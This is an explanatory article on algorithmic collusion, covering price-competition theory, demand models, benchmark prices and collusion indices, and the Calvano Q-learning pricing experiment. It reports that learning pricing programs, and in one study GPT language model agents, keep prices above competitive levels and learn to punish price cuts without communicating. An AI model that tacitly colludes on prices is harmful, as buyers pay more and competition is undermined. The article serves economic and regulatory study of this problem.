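# Algorithmic Collusion Between Learning Sellers of Differentiated Products

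## Price competition, collusion and learning software

Algorithmic collusion refers to the concern that pricing software used by rival sellers may keep prices above the competitive level, even though no person agreed to it. Such software is common. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set prices for roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. According to an article from the American Antitrust Institute (2025), the term covers several overlapping ways in which pricing algorithms can undermine competition, though some people reserve it for programs that learn by themselves to avoid competing. Most of the dispute among economists concerns these learning programs and rests on an older theory of how sellers compete on price.

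### Identical and differentiated goods

The standard model goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who sketched it in 1883. Two sellers offer the same good, have the same cost per unit, and each set a price without knowing the other's. Buyers see both prices and take the lower one. Suppose the good costs 10 to supply and both sellers charge 14. A seller who drops to 13.99 earns a cent less per unit but gains the whole market. The same incentive to undercut exists at practically every price above 10. It ends at 10, because a higher price would lose every buyer and a lower one would lose money on every unit. This is the competitive price, or Nash price (p^N), at which no seller can gain by changing its own price in a single round. Two sellers are thus enough to bring price down to cost. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because few real markets with two sellers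 look like that.

One reason prices don't fall to cost is that goods differ. Suppose two coffee sellers each sell 100 bags at 4 above cost, for a profit of 400. If the coffees were identical, a seller that cut its price by 1 would win all 100 of its rival's buyers and raise its profit to 600. If many buyers have a favourite and only 20 switch, the cut lowers its profit to 360, because the seller also earns 1 less on each bag it was already selling. Undercutting therefore stops being profitable at some price above cost. How far above depends on how readily buyers switch, which most of the simulations represent with a differentiation parameter, μ, in the demand formula. As μ falls to 0, the goods become perfect substitutes.

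A margin over cost is not a sign of collusion. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) treats competitive prices as those that would prevail without coordination. He notes that these prices can exceed cost wherever a firm has some market power of its own.

The monopoly price (p^M) maximises the sellers' joint profit. It is higher than the competitive price (p^N) because some buyers switch to the rival when one seller raises its price. A separate seller counts those buyers as lost, but a single owner of both businesses would still be selling to them and so would set higher prices. Any price above p^N is supra-competitive, whatever the cause.

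### Repeated play and the threat of competition

A small table can show the sellers' problem. Each seller can set a low, competitive price or a high, monopoly price, and the entries show what the seller on the left earns in one round. The numbers are half those in an example by Harrington.

| | Rival prices low | Rival prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices low** | 1 | 3 |
| **Seller prices high** | 0.5 | 2 |

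The two sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival prices low, a seller earns 1 by pricing low and 0.5 by pricing high. If the rival prices high, the seller earns 3 by pricing low and 2 by pricing high. The low price is better either way, so in a single round both sellers price low and earn 1, although each would earn 2 if both priced high.

Sellers in real markets meet repeatedly, so a price cut today can bring a response from rivals tomorrow. The discount factor, δ, measures how much sellers value future profits relative to current ones. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that one euro in the next period is worth δ euros now, where δ = 1/(1+R) and R is the interest rate per period.

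The simplest threat, which economists usually trace to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, is a return to competition for ever. Each seller charges the monopoly price as long as everybody has done so, and the competitive price in every round after anyone has cut. Write πM for one seller's profit per round at the monopoly price, πN for its profit at the competitive price, and πD for what it earns in the one round in which it undercuts. A seller who keeps to the high price earns

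πM + δπM + δ²πM + … = πM / (1 − δ).

A seller who undercuts earns πD once and πN from then on:

πD + δπN + δ²πN + … = πD + δπN / (1 − δ).

Keeping the price high is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives πM ≥ (1 − δ)πD + δπN, and collecting the terms in δ gives

**δ ≥ (πD − πM) / (πD − πN).**

The numerator is the immediate gain from undercutting. The denominator is that gain plus πM − πN, the loss in each later round. With the profits in the table, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. A seller with δ = 0.6 earns 5 in present value by keeping the price high and 4.5 by undercutting. A seller with δ = 0.4 earns about 3.3 by keeping the price high and 3.7 by undercutting, so the high price does not last.

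For identical goods, Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same threshold of 1/2 for two sellers, since the undercutter doubles its profit for one round and then earns nothing. With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so a third seller raises it to 2/3. Differentiation has opposing effects on the threshold. It lowers πD, because an undercutter wins fewer buyers, but it also raises πN, because sellers compete less intensely, and this weakens the threat of punishment.

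Instead of punishing an undercutter for ever, sellers may fight for a few rounds and then go back to the high price. In the table, one round of fighting is not quite enough to deter undercutting, because the undercutter gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round, and the later loss counts for less if δ is below 1. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, so δ must be about 0.62 or more. A punishment of any length has to meet two conditions set out by Ivaldi and colleagues. It must reduce the undercutter's profit enough to deter undercutting, and the other sellers must find it in their own interest to carry it out. A return to the competitive price always meets the second condition, since no seller can do better than charge that price while the rest are charging it.

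Patience is probably not the main obstacle in practice. At 5% interest a year, a seller who sets prices once a year has a δ of about 0.95, and one who sets them daily has a δ above 0.999. Both are far above one half, provided that rivals notice a cut within a round. It is less clear whether sellers would ever arrive at such strategies. Under the folk theorem of game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes as equilibria, always including permanent competition. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. The textbook chapter *16.6 Supergames* adds that the argument assumes players know their own profits and their rivals', and know that everyone else is maximising too. A program that starts out knowing nothing about demand falls far short of these assumptions.

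### Agreement, tacit collusion and high prices

Harrington defines collusion as firms' use of strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme. A firm that keeps its price above the competitive level does better later because its rivals keep their prices up too, and a firm that cuts its price does worse because they punish it. The defining feature is the causal link between a firm's current price and its rivals' future prices. Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract that has to enforce itself because no court will.

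Under *explicit* collusion, firms communicate and promise each other to keep prices up. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged sellers of posters on Amazon Marketplace with such a scheme, alleging that they first agreed to coordinate their prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. Under *tacit* collusion, firms reach the same kind of scheme without any agreement, each pricing high because it expects a cut to bring retaliation. Ivaldi and colleagues remark that "tacit coordination" might be a better name for lawyers, since no communication is needed. Both forms need the reward and the punishment, but firms arrive at them differently. As Harrington reads it, American law forbids certain ways of arriving at collusion but does not forbid collusion itself.

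Prices can also be high without a collusive scheme. Harrington's example is a government price floor above the competitive level, which gives every firm a supra-competitive price and no reason to punish another. In another case, two Amazon sellers used software to price a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program roughly matched the rival's price, and the other set a price 27% above it. Each increase triggered the next, and the price reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody stepped in, though neither program was enforcing a profitable price on the other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which learning programs keep prices high without punishment because the programs' estimation errors are correlated.

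Unlike Harrington, Bichler and colleagues count as algorithmic collusion any supra-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being programmed to. Their definition is easier to apply because it needs only a price and a benchmark, but it would include the correlated errors. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same simulation shows collusion or a failure of learning. The difference matters in practice because a seller that cuts its price will lose by it if a threat is holding prices up, whereas a better program would find the cut and keep the profit if the cause is poor learning.

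### Fixed rules and learning programs

Much pricing software follows a fixed rule such as "match the lowest price, but never go below cost". A person chose the rule and can read it to work out how the software will respond to a rival. The rule stays the same even if it performs badly. Such a rule may still keep prices high, because a rival has little reason to cut its price if it knows the cut will be matched.

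A learning program changes its own pricing rule. It posts a price, records the profit, revises its estimate of how good that price is, and chooses again. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, but sometimes tries another to gain information, which is called exploration. In most cases it sees only the profit from the price it charged and has to estimate what other prices would have earned. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) points out that many of these programs are much simpler than the deep learning behind modern artificial intelligence.

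Harrington divides such a program into a pricing rule, which assigns a price to each situation, and a learning algorithm, which modifies that rule based on results. The owner picks the measure of success, usually profit, and the general type of program, but may be unable to predict the resulting prices or even explain them afterwards.

Even a very simple program can follow a collusive rule, provided that its price can depend on what happened before. Suppose there are two possible prices, and the program stores only what both sellers charged in the last round. It can then face four situations (both high, both low, and one of each in either order). A rule sets one of the two prices for each situation, so there are sixteen possible rules. One sets the low price in every situation, which is plain competition. Another sets the high price after both sellers priced high and the low price after anything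 else, which is the permanent threat from the derivation above. A third sets the high price after both priced high or both priced low, and the low price otherwise, so the punishment lasts a single round. A program without any such memory cannot punish a price cut, because its price tomorrow cannot depend on what sellers charge today.

It is much harder to say whether learning leads to those rules. Some learning algorithms are certain to find the best reply eventually if the rival follows a fixed rule, but when the rival is also learning, the best reply keeps changing. Harrington notes that the process may never settle, and that if it does, theory doesn't determine where.

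### How the question arose

Simulations of learning sellers predate the debate about algorithmic collusion. Waltman and Kaymak published one in 2008, where sellers chose quantities rather than prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the concept of algorithmic collusion to about 2015 and to two works that had little in common.

*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) comes from revenue management, the study of how airlines, hotels and similar firms set prices. Practitioners often fitted demand models that left out competitors, reasoning that data from a competitive market would reflect the effect of competition anyway. The paper analyses two sellers who both do this, each estimating demand from only its own past prices and sales. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate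 demand, prices can converge to the competitive level, the cooperative level, or one of many other points that depend on where they started. The sellers sometimes earn more than they would at the competitive price. Neither uses the other's price, so neither can be punishing the other, which makes this an early case of high prices without collusion in Harrington's sense.

The other work, Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2016), was theoretical. It models firms that commit to a pricing algorithm for a while and can revise it later. Rivals may discover the algorithm before it is revised. For certain parameter ranges, every equilibrium brings long-run joint profits close to those of a monopolist. This is a much stronger claim than the folk theorem, under which high prices are one of many possible outcomes. But the firms in the model choose their algorithms strategically, and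 the result does not show that a program learning by trial and error would reach the same outcome.

Lawyers took up the subject at the same time. In their 2015 working paper *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke sorted the possible cases by how much humans had done. In "Messenger", people form a cartel and use computers to run it, as in the poster case. In "Hub and Spoke", many competitors use one algorithm to determine their prices. In "Predictable Agent", each firm separately designs a program that reacts in predictable ways, aware that the others are doing something similar. In "Autonomous Machine", the firms only set a goal such as profit, and the programs determine how to pursue it. Ezrachi and Stucke saw neither agreement nor intent in this last case and called liability unclear. They had no evidence that such programs would collude. A few years later, Harrington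 still assumed that they could, and left open how easily it would happen in markets as complicated as real ones.

Simulations by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made this a major research topic. They reported that programs using a simple learning rule, Q-learning, consistently reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, and that the programs punished price cuts for a while before gradually returning to high prices. Researchers have argued ever since about how general this result is and whether the punishments are what keep prices high. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, ran a more modern type of learning program in much the same simulated market. It could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds of pricing, and in 36% of the simulations the programs had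 learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Where no such punishments supported high prices, a seller could typically have gained only hundredths of a percent by cutting its price, and a program learning from its own profits might never detect so small a gain.

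## Specifying demand and computing the benchmark prices

To interpret the price that two programs settle on in a simulation, say 1.78, a researcher needs to know what competing sellers would charge in the same market (p^N) and what a single owner would charge (p^M). Both benchmarks depend on cost and on demand, meaning how much each seller sells at every combination of prices. The researcher chooses the demand formula in a simulation, but an investigator of a real market has to estimate it, and a mistake such as leaving out rivals' prices shifts both benchmarks.

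### Logit demand

Most of the simulations copy the logit formula that Calvano and colleagues used. With n sellers, seller i sells

**q_i = e^((a_i − p_i)/μ) / [e^(a_0/μ) + Σ_j e^((a_j − p_j)/μ)]**,

where the sum runs over all n sellers. The quantity q_i is a share of all potential buyers, so it lies between 0 and 1. The price is p_i, and a_i is the quality of the good in money terms. The term a_0 is the appeal of the outside good, which stands for buying nothing or buying from somebody outside the model. A higher a_0 draws buyers away from every seller.

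The formula can be read as describing buyers who each value a good at its quality plus a personal liking for it, subtract the price, and pick the best option. The differentiation parameter μ then measures how widely these likings vary. Suppose two equally good products cost 1.50 and 1.60. The ratio of their sales is e^(0.10/μ), so the cheaper one sells 2.7 times as much at μ = 0.1, 1.5 times as much at μ = 0.25, and 1.2 times as much at μ = 0.5. Since μ is an amount of money, converting the prices from dollars to cents means also multiplying μ by 100 to describe the same buyers.

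The own-price elasticity is the percentage change in a seller's sales when its own price rises by 1%. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change when a rival's price rises by 1%. If seller i raises its price slightly, its sales fall at the rate q_i(1 − q_i)/μ and each rival's sales rise at the rate q_i·q_j/μ. Converting these to percentages gives

- own-price elasticity: −p_i(1 − q_i)/μ
- cross-price elasticity with respect to seller j's price: p_j·q_j/μ.

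The cross-price elasticity with respect to seller j's price is the same for all of its rivals. When seller j raises its price, the buyers it loses spread over the other options in proportion to those options' existing shares, even if one rival's product is nearly a copy of seller j's and another's is quite different. This describes some markets poorly, but that matters less in a simulation where all the sellers are alike.

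### Papers that define μ the other way round

In the formula above, μ divides the price, so a low μ means close substitutes. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, instead multiply the price by μ, so a high μ means buyers are more sensitive to price. The usual value of 0.25 becomes 4 in their notation. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) also multiplies the price by μ, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) multiplies it by a "temperature" τ. At τ = 0, two sellers split the market equally whatever they charge, and as τ grows without limit, the cheaper seller takes the whole market.

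*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) divides by μ in its demand formula but describes the goods as perfect substitutes when μ goes to infinity. Under that formula, buyers would ignore prices in that limit. The description is presumably a slip, since the paper's baseline μ of 1/4 and competitive price of 1.47 match those of Calvano and colleagues. Readers can check any paper by putting two different prices into its formula and doubling μ. If the cheaper seller's share goes up, μ measures price sensitivity rather than differentiation.

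### The logit benchmarks

Take n equal sellers with quality a and cost c per unit. A seller that raises its price by a small amount gains that amount on each of its q sales. It also loses buyers at the rate q(1 − q)/μ, and with each of them the margin p − c. At the competitive price the gain and the loss are equal:

q = (p − c)·q(1 − q)/μ, which gives **p^N = c + μ/(1 − q)**.

A single owner would raise all n prices together and lose only the buyers who leave for the outside good. Sales of each product now fall at the lower rate q(1 − nq)/μ, and the same reasoning gives

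**p^M = c + μ/(1 − nq)**.

The two formulas differ only in the denominator. The competitive price formula divides by the share of buyers who do not buy from this seller, and the monopoly price formula divides by the share who do not buy from any seller.

Since q depends on the price, neither formula gives the answer in one step. We can find p^N by guessing a price, computing q, putting q into the formula to get a new price, and repeating. With quality 2, cost 1, an outside good of 0 and μ = 0.25, a first guess of 1.50 leads to 1.470 and then 1.473, where it stays. The same procedure fails for p^M. A guess of 1.90 leads to about 2.0, then 1.8, then 2.6, and the swings keep growing. Searching directly for the common price with the highest joint profit is safer, and Lee (2026) does this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

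Profits provide a check. Substituting the price formulas into (p − c)q gives πN = p^N − c − μ for each seller under competition and πM = (p^M − c − μ)/n under monopoly. For the standard duopoly the results are:

| μ | p^N | p^M | πN | πM | Buyers served at p^N | Buyers served at p^M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.87 | 0.100 | 0.383 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.223 | 0.337 | 94% | 73% |
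| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.19 | 0.299 | 0.344 | 75% | 58% |

The middle row is the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, which much of the later work also uses. The own-price elasticity is −3.1 at p^N and −4.9 at p^M, so a seller at p^M has a good deal to gain by undercutting its rival. Its best reply to a rival at 1.92 is a price of about 1.66, which earns 0.412 for one round. With these profits, the condition for permanent punishment from the previous section gives a minimum discount factor of just under 0.4, in line with the roughly 40% that Calvano and colleagues report.

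The competitive price falls towards cost as the goods become closer substitutes. The monopoly price is lower at μ = 0.1 than at 0.25, but it rises back towards 2 as μ falls to 0, because nearly every buyer will then pay anything up to the quality of the good. The monopoly price changes because μ affects both which seller a buyer chooses and whether they buy at all in the logit formula. Varying μ to study substitutability therefore also changes total demand.

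The gap between the benchmark prices widens as the number of sellers grows. With four sellers and μ = 0.25, Lee computes a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05, with profits per seller of 0.08 and 0.20. Each seller has more rivals to lose buyers to, which lowers p^N. A single owner of all four products is more likely to have one that suits a given buyer, so it can charge more.

The outside good barely affects the competitive price, but without it the monopoly price has no limit. If there is no outside good, two equal sellers each serve half the buyers, so p^N = c + 2μ, which is 1.50 instead of 1.47. A single owner of both products could then keep raising its prices without losing any buyers, so the monopoly price is infinite, as Nisan and Zerah note. Estimating the monopoly price in a real market therefore requires knowing how many buyers would give up the product altogether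 if every seller raised its price, which can't be learned from data on how buyers switch between sellers.

### Linear demand

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, run simulations with both logit and linear demand. In the linear version, with equal sellers,

**q_i = α − βp_i + γ·(average price of the rivals)**.

Here α sets the size of the market, β is the number of sales a seller loses when it raises its price by one unit, and γ is the number it gains when its rivals' average price rises by one unit. By assumption, β is larger than γ, so sales fall when all prices rise together. The own-price elasticity is −βp_i/q_i and the cross-price elasticity is γp_j/((n − 1)q_i). Both change along the demand curve, since a given loss of units is a larger percentage when sales are small.

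These benchmarks need no repeated guessing. Setting the effect of a small price change on profit to zero gives

p^N = (α + βc)/(2β − γ) and p^M = (α + (β − γ)c)/(2(β − γ)).

In one example by Bichler and colleagues, α = 0.48, β = 0.9, γ = 0.6 and cost is zero. The competitive price is then 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80.

γ alone does not measure substitutability, because a higher γ also adds to total demand. In this example, raising γ from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the competitive price from 0.32 to 0.40, although closer substitutes should lower it. Raising β and γ by the same amount makes the goods closer substitutes without changing total demand. Increasing both by 0.9 from the γ = 0.6 case, to β = 1.8 and γ = 1.5, leaves the monopoly price at 0.80 and lowers the competitive price from 0.40 to 0.23.

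### Constant elasticity of substitution

Economists who study trade often use demand with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If one seller's price rises by 1% relative to another's, its sales fall by about σ% relative to the other's. Atkeson and Burstein (2008) used a version with two layers in their work on international prices. Buyers substitute between sellers in a group with elasticity σ (which they write as ρ), and between the group and everything else with a lower elasticity η. For sellers of equal quality, demand is

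**q_i = K·p_i^(−σ)·P^(σ − η)**, with P = (Σ_j p_j^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

where K is the size of the market and P is the price level of the group.

If seller i raises its price by 1%, its sales fall by σ% as long as P stays the same. But P rises by s_i%, where s_i is the seller's share of the group's revenue, and this gives back (σ − η)s_i% of the sales. The size of the own-price elasticity is therefore

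**ε = σ − (σ − η)s = σ(1 − s) + ηs**.

The cross-price elasticity with respect to seller j's price is (σ − η)s_j. A very small seller faces an own-price elasticity close to σ, because almost all of its competition comes from within the group. A seller with nearly all of the group's revenue faces an own-price elasticity close to η.

Profit is highest at a price of c·ε/(ε − 1). Setting s = 1/n gives the competitive price for n equal sellers. If a single owner raises all the prices by 1%, P also rises by 1% and sales fall by σ − (σ − η) = η percent. The monopoly price is therefore c·η/(η − 1), which does not depend on σ. With two sellers and η = 1.5, for example, the monopoly price is 3c. If σ = 4, each seller faces an elasticity of 2.75 and the competitive price is 1.57c. If σ = 10, the elasticity is 5.75 and the competitive price is 1.21c. Because σ moves only the competitive price, it is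 a cleaner way to vary substitutability than μ.

The monopoly price is finite only if η is above 1, and it is implausibly high if η is only slightly above 1. Atkeson and Burstein set η close to 1 to keep each sector's share of spending roughly constant. But at η = 1.01 the monopoly price would be 101 times cost, and a market price of 3c would lie only about 1% of the way from p^N to p^M. Their main analysis also has sellers choosing quantities rather than prices, which requires a different elasticity formula, 1/ε = (1 − s)/σ + s/η. Using that formula for sellers who set prices would raise the calculated competitive price in the first example from 1.57c to 1.85c, which could hide a real price increase.

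Some versions of the model have only one layer. In *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (2026), buyers divide a fixed budget between the sellers and an outside good, and the own-price elasticity is σ − (σ − 1)b, where b is the seller's share of the whole budget. This is the formula above with η = 1. The monopoly price is still finite because buyers can move their spending to the outside good. How readily they do so depends on σ, so σ affects both benchmark prices in this version, as μ does under logit.

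The choice between logit and constant elasticity also affects how benchmarks respond to cost. *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers* (2024) finds that markups work as amounts of money under logit and as percentages of the price under constant elasticity. If cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10, the competitive price rises by 0.09 in the standard logit duopoly and by 0.16 in the constant-elasticity example with σ = 4. An investigator who saw an increase of 0.16 could therefore take it for ordinary competition under constant elasticity but for a widening of margins under logit.

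### Profit gain and price index

With the benchmarks in hand, researchers usually reduce a market to a single number. The most common is the profit gain,

**Δ = (π̄ − πN)/(πM − πN)**,

where π̄ is the average profit per seller. It is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. A price index does the same with prices:

**price index = (p̄ − p^N)/(p^M − p^N)**.

The symbols also vary between papers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) uses Δ for the price index. Eschenbaum and colleagues use Δ for an individual seller's profit gain and M for the market's.

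The profit gain Δ and the price index agree at 0 and 1 but differ in between, because profit rises quickly just above p^N and flattens out near p^M. In the standard duopoly with μ = 0.25, a common price of 1.62 gives a Δ of 0.50 and a price index of 0.33. A common price of 1.77 gives a Δ of 0.85 and a price index of 0.65, so a Δ of 0.85 corresponds to a price only about two-thirds of the way from p^N to p^M.

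When sellers raise prices above the monopoly price, so many buyers leave that profit falls, and Δ falls with it, while the price index keeps rising. If both sellers in the standard duopoly charge 2.35, they earn the same profit as at the competitive price of 1.47, so Δ is 0, but the price index is 1.94. Someone who looked only at Δ would conclude that the market was competitive, even though buyers were paying 60% more than the competitive price.

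Lee let four copies of a GPT language model set prices against each other. The average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price p^M of 2.05, and the price index was 1.78. But the average Δ was −0.15, which by itself would suggest unusually fierce competition. Lee therefore reports both the price index and Δ, and puts markets priced more than 0.30 above p^M in a separate category.

An average Δ can also hide large differences between the sellers' profits. Suppose three of Lee's four sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth undercuts them at 1.50. The fourth earns 0.34, an individual profit gain of about 2.2, while the other three earn slightly less than they would under competition. The market's Δ is 0.53, which looks like moderately successful collusion even though it comes from one seller undercutting the others in a single round.

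The same Δ can also correspond to different amounts of harm in different markets. Under logit demand, the average benefit to a potential buyer is μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula, up to a constant. The next table uses this measure to compare standard duopolies with a Δ of 0.5.

| μ | Price at Δ = 0.5 | Increase over p^N | Price index | Loss per potential buyer |
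|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 24% | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 1.62 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 6% | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Buyers lose more than three times as much in the first market as in the last, largely because the gap between p^N and p^M is wider there. If Δ falls a little as μ falls in a simulation, the harm to buyers may still have grown.

Δ is also more sensitive to measurement error when goods are very different. At μ = 0.5, full monopoly raises each seller's profit by only 15%, so an error of 0.01 in measured profit changes Δ by 0.23, compared with 0.04 at μ = 0.1. For real markets, where costs are seldom known exactly, it seems wise to report prices and profits alongside any index.

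### How a coarse price grid raises Δ

Many learning programs can choose only from a fixed list of prices. Calvano and colleagues used 15 equally spaced prices, from a little below p^N to a little above p^M. In the standard duopoly, neighbouring prices are about 0.039 apart, and the competitive price of 1.473 falls between two listed prices, 1.466 and 1.505. Calvano and colleagues point out that Δ is about −2% if both sellers charge 1.466 and about 12% if both charge 1.505.

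Sellers can have a Δ of 12% without making any mistake, because logit demand has two competitive prices on this grid, although it has only one when prices are continuous. If both sellers charge 1.505, each earns 0.23628. A seller that cuts its price to 1.466 earns slightly less, 0.23621, which is enough to make 1.505 a Nash price on the grid. Two sellers with no memory and no interest in the future could stay there indefinitely without any punishment.

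For identical goods, *How language model agents reshape price competition* derives a rule for how far above cost prices can stay without collusion. Suppose all n sellers charge k steps above cost. Each gets 1/n of the buyers at a margin of k steps. If one undercuts the others by a step, it gets all the buyers at a margin of k − 1 steps. Not undercutting is at least as profitable if k is no more than n/(n − 1). Two sellers can therefore stay up to two steps above cost without colluding, but three or more can stay only one step above. The paper's charts mark this whole range of prices as competitive instead of showing a single line.

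Small values of Δ need to be read with the price grid in mind. When Calvano and colleagues made their programs short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, which they compare with the 12% that could come from the grid. Their main results, with Δ between 70% and 90%, are much too large for rounding to explain.

A finer grid removes most of the rounding but makes learning harder. A program that remembers both sellers' last prices needs an estimate for each price it could set after each pair of previous prices. That is 15³ = 3,375 estimates with 15 prices and 8 million with 200. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* refined the grid from 15 to 200 prices while keeping training at 2 million rounds, and the average collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, though prices stayed above the competitive level. Rounding on the original grid cannot explain so large a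 fall, and the paper attributes it to exploration spread too thinly over the larger table of estimates. Calvano and colleagues, who let their programs run until their behaviour had settled, found a Δ of 70% with 100 prices, down from 85% with 15. A lower Δ on a finer grid may therefore mean only that the programs had too little time to learn, and a fair comparison has to increase exploration along with the number of prices.

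## Running the standard experiment with Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs set prices in the standard duopoly, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92, to see where the prices would settle. They chose Q-learning because it is popular among computer scientists and has only a few settings, each with a clear economic meaning. They concede that little information exists about the software that firms use to set prices.

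### The table and the update formula

Each program chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and stores what both sellers charged in the last round. There are therefore 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. The program keeps an estimate for each price in each situation, which makes a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s and then choosing the price with the highest estimate in every later round. The program treats the rival's last price only as part of the situation.

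Both programs set their prices at the same time. Each then observes its own profit, π, and the new situation, s′, and corrects the one entry it has just used:

**Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]**,

where the maximum runs over the 15 prices a′ available in the new situation. The square brackets contain a fresh estimate, made up of the profit just earned and the discounted value of the best entry in the new situation. The learning rate, α, sets how far the old value moves towards the fresh one.

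Suppose both sellers charged 1.54 last round and now charge 1.78. The program's old entry for this move is 5.0, its profit is 0.32, and its best entry for the new situation is 6.0. With δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.02. With α = 0.15, the updated entry is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 6.02, or about 5.15. The other 3,374 entries stay the same, which is the main reason Q-learning is slow. For comparison, earning the competitive profit in every round is worth 0.223/(1 − 0.95), or about 4.5, and the monopoly profit about 6.7.

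The last term of the formula lets a program learn that a price cut can affect later profits. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.322. A seller that drops to 1.62 earns 0.353 in that round, a gain of 0.031. The cut will still look worse than staying at 1.78 if the best entry in the situation it leads to is at least 0.033 lower than the best entry after staying, since 0.95 × 0.033 is about 0.031. This can happen without anyone programming a punishment, as long as the rival responds to price cuts in a way that lowers later profits and the program tries the cut often enough to find out.

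### Exploration, starting values and the stopping rule

In the baseline, each entry in the table starts at the discounted profit that its price would earn against a rival choosing prices at random. Each price has the same starting value in all 225 situations, so the highest-valued price in a new program's table doesn't depend on what either seller charged before. Any tendency to reward or punish the rival therefore has to come from learning.

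To explore, each program picks one of the 15 prices at random with probability

**ε = e^(−βt)**,

where t is the number of rounds so far and β sets how fast exploration fades. In the remaining rounds it picks the price with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues report their most detailed results for α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004. At these settings, a program picks at random in 67% of rounds after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Random exploration alone produces about 20 visits to each entry. After 20 updates, the starting value has a weight of 0.85^20, or about 4%.

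A session ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds if that never happens. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 values of β up to 0.00002.

### Why a learning rival removes the convergence guarantee

Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an environment whose rules stay the same. In such an environment, a Q-learning program is certain to find the best rule eventually if it keeps trying every action in every situation and its exploration fades suitably. A rival that follows a fixed pricing rule provides such an environment. It responds to any given pair of prices the same way each time, so the program can average its experiences to estimate the value of each action more accurately.

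A rival that is also learning doesn't respond in the same way each time. It may answer a cut from 1.78 to 1.62 with a random price early in training and with a low price later. The program blends both experiences into a single entry, although the early ones no longer describe the rival. When the program then changes its own behaviour, the rival's entries go out of date as well. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that researchers understand convergence well for one Q-learning program but much less well for several learning together.

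Calvano and colleagues therefore had to check for convergence after the fact, and nearly all of their sessions met the stopping rule. This shows that the programs' behaviour became stable, but not that each had found the best reply to the other. Stability also depends on exploration ending. At the midpoint of the settings (α = 0.125 and β = 0.00001), sessions took 850,000 rounds on average, by which time each program was exploring about once in 5,000 rounds. Across all the settings, convergence took from about 400,000 rounds to several million. At five minutes a round, 850,000 rounds would take eight years. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

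### Where prices settle

Average Δ was between 70% and 90% at every combination of learning rate and exploration speed. At the settings used for the detailed results it was 85%, but the sessions ended in several different ways:

| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers keep the same constant price | 28% | 87% |
| Sellers keep different constant prices | 37% | 86% |
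| Prices repeat every two rounds | 24% | 85% |
| Prices repeat over three or more rounds | 12% | 79% |

Only about a quarter of the sessions therefore ended with a single steady price, even though the two programs were identical at the start. Calvano and colleagues suggest that sellers in the two-round cycles may be alternating around a price that is missing from the grid. They think the longer cycles may reflect the difficulty of coordinating by trial and error. Profits were lower in these longer cycles, but still far higher than under competition.

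When both sellers settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, followed by 1.82 and 1.74. None of these sessions ended below 1.62, and a few ended slightly above the monopoly price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reproduced the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and a fixed 2 million rounds of training. The average price index was 0.67, about the value expected for a Δ of 85% in this market.

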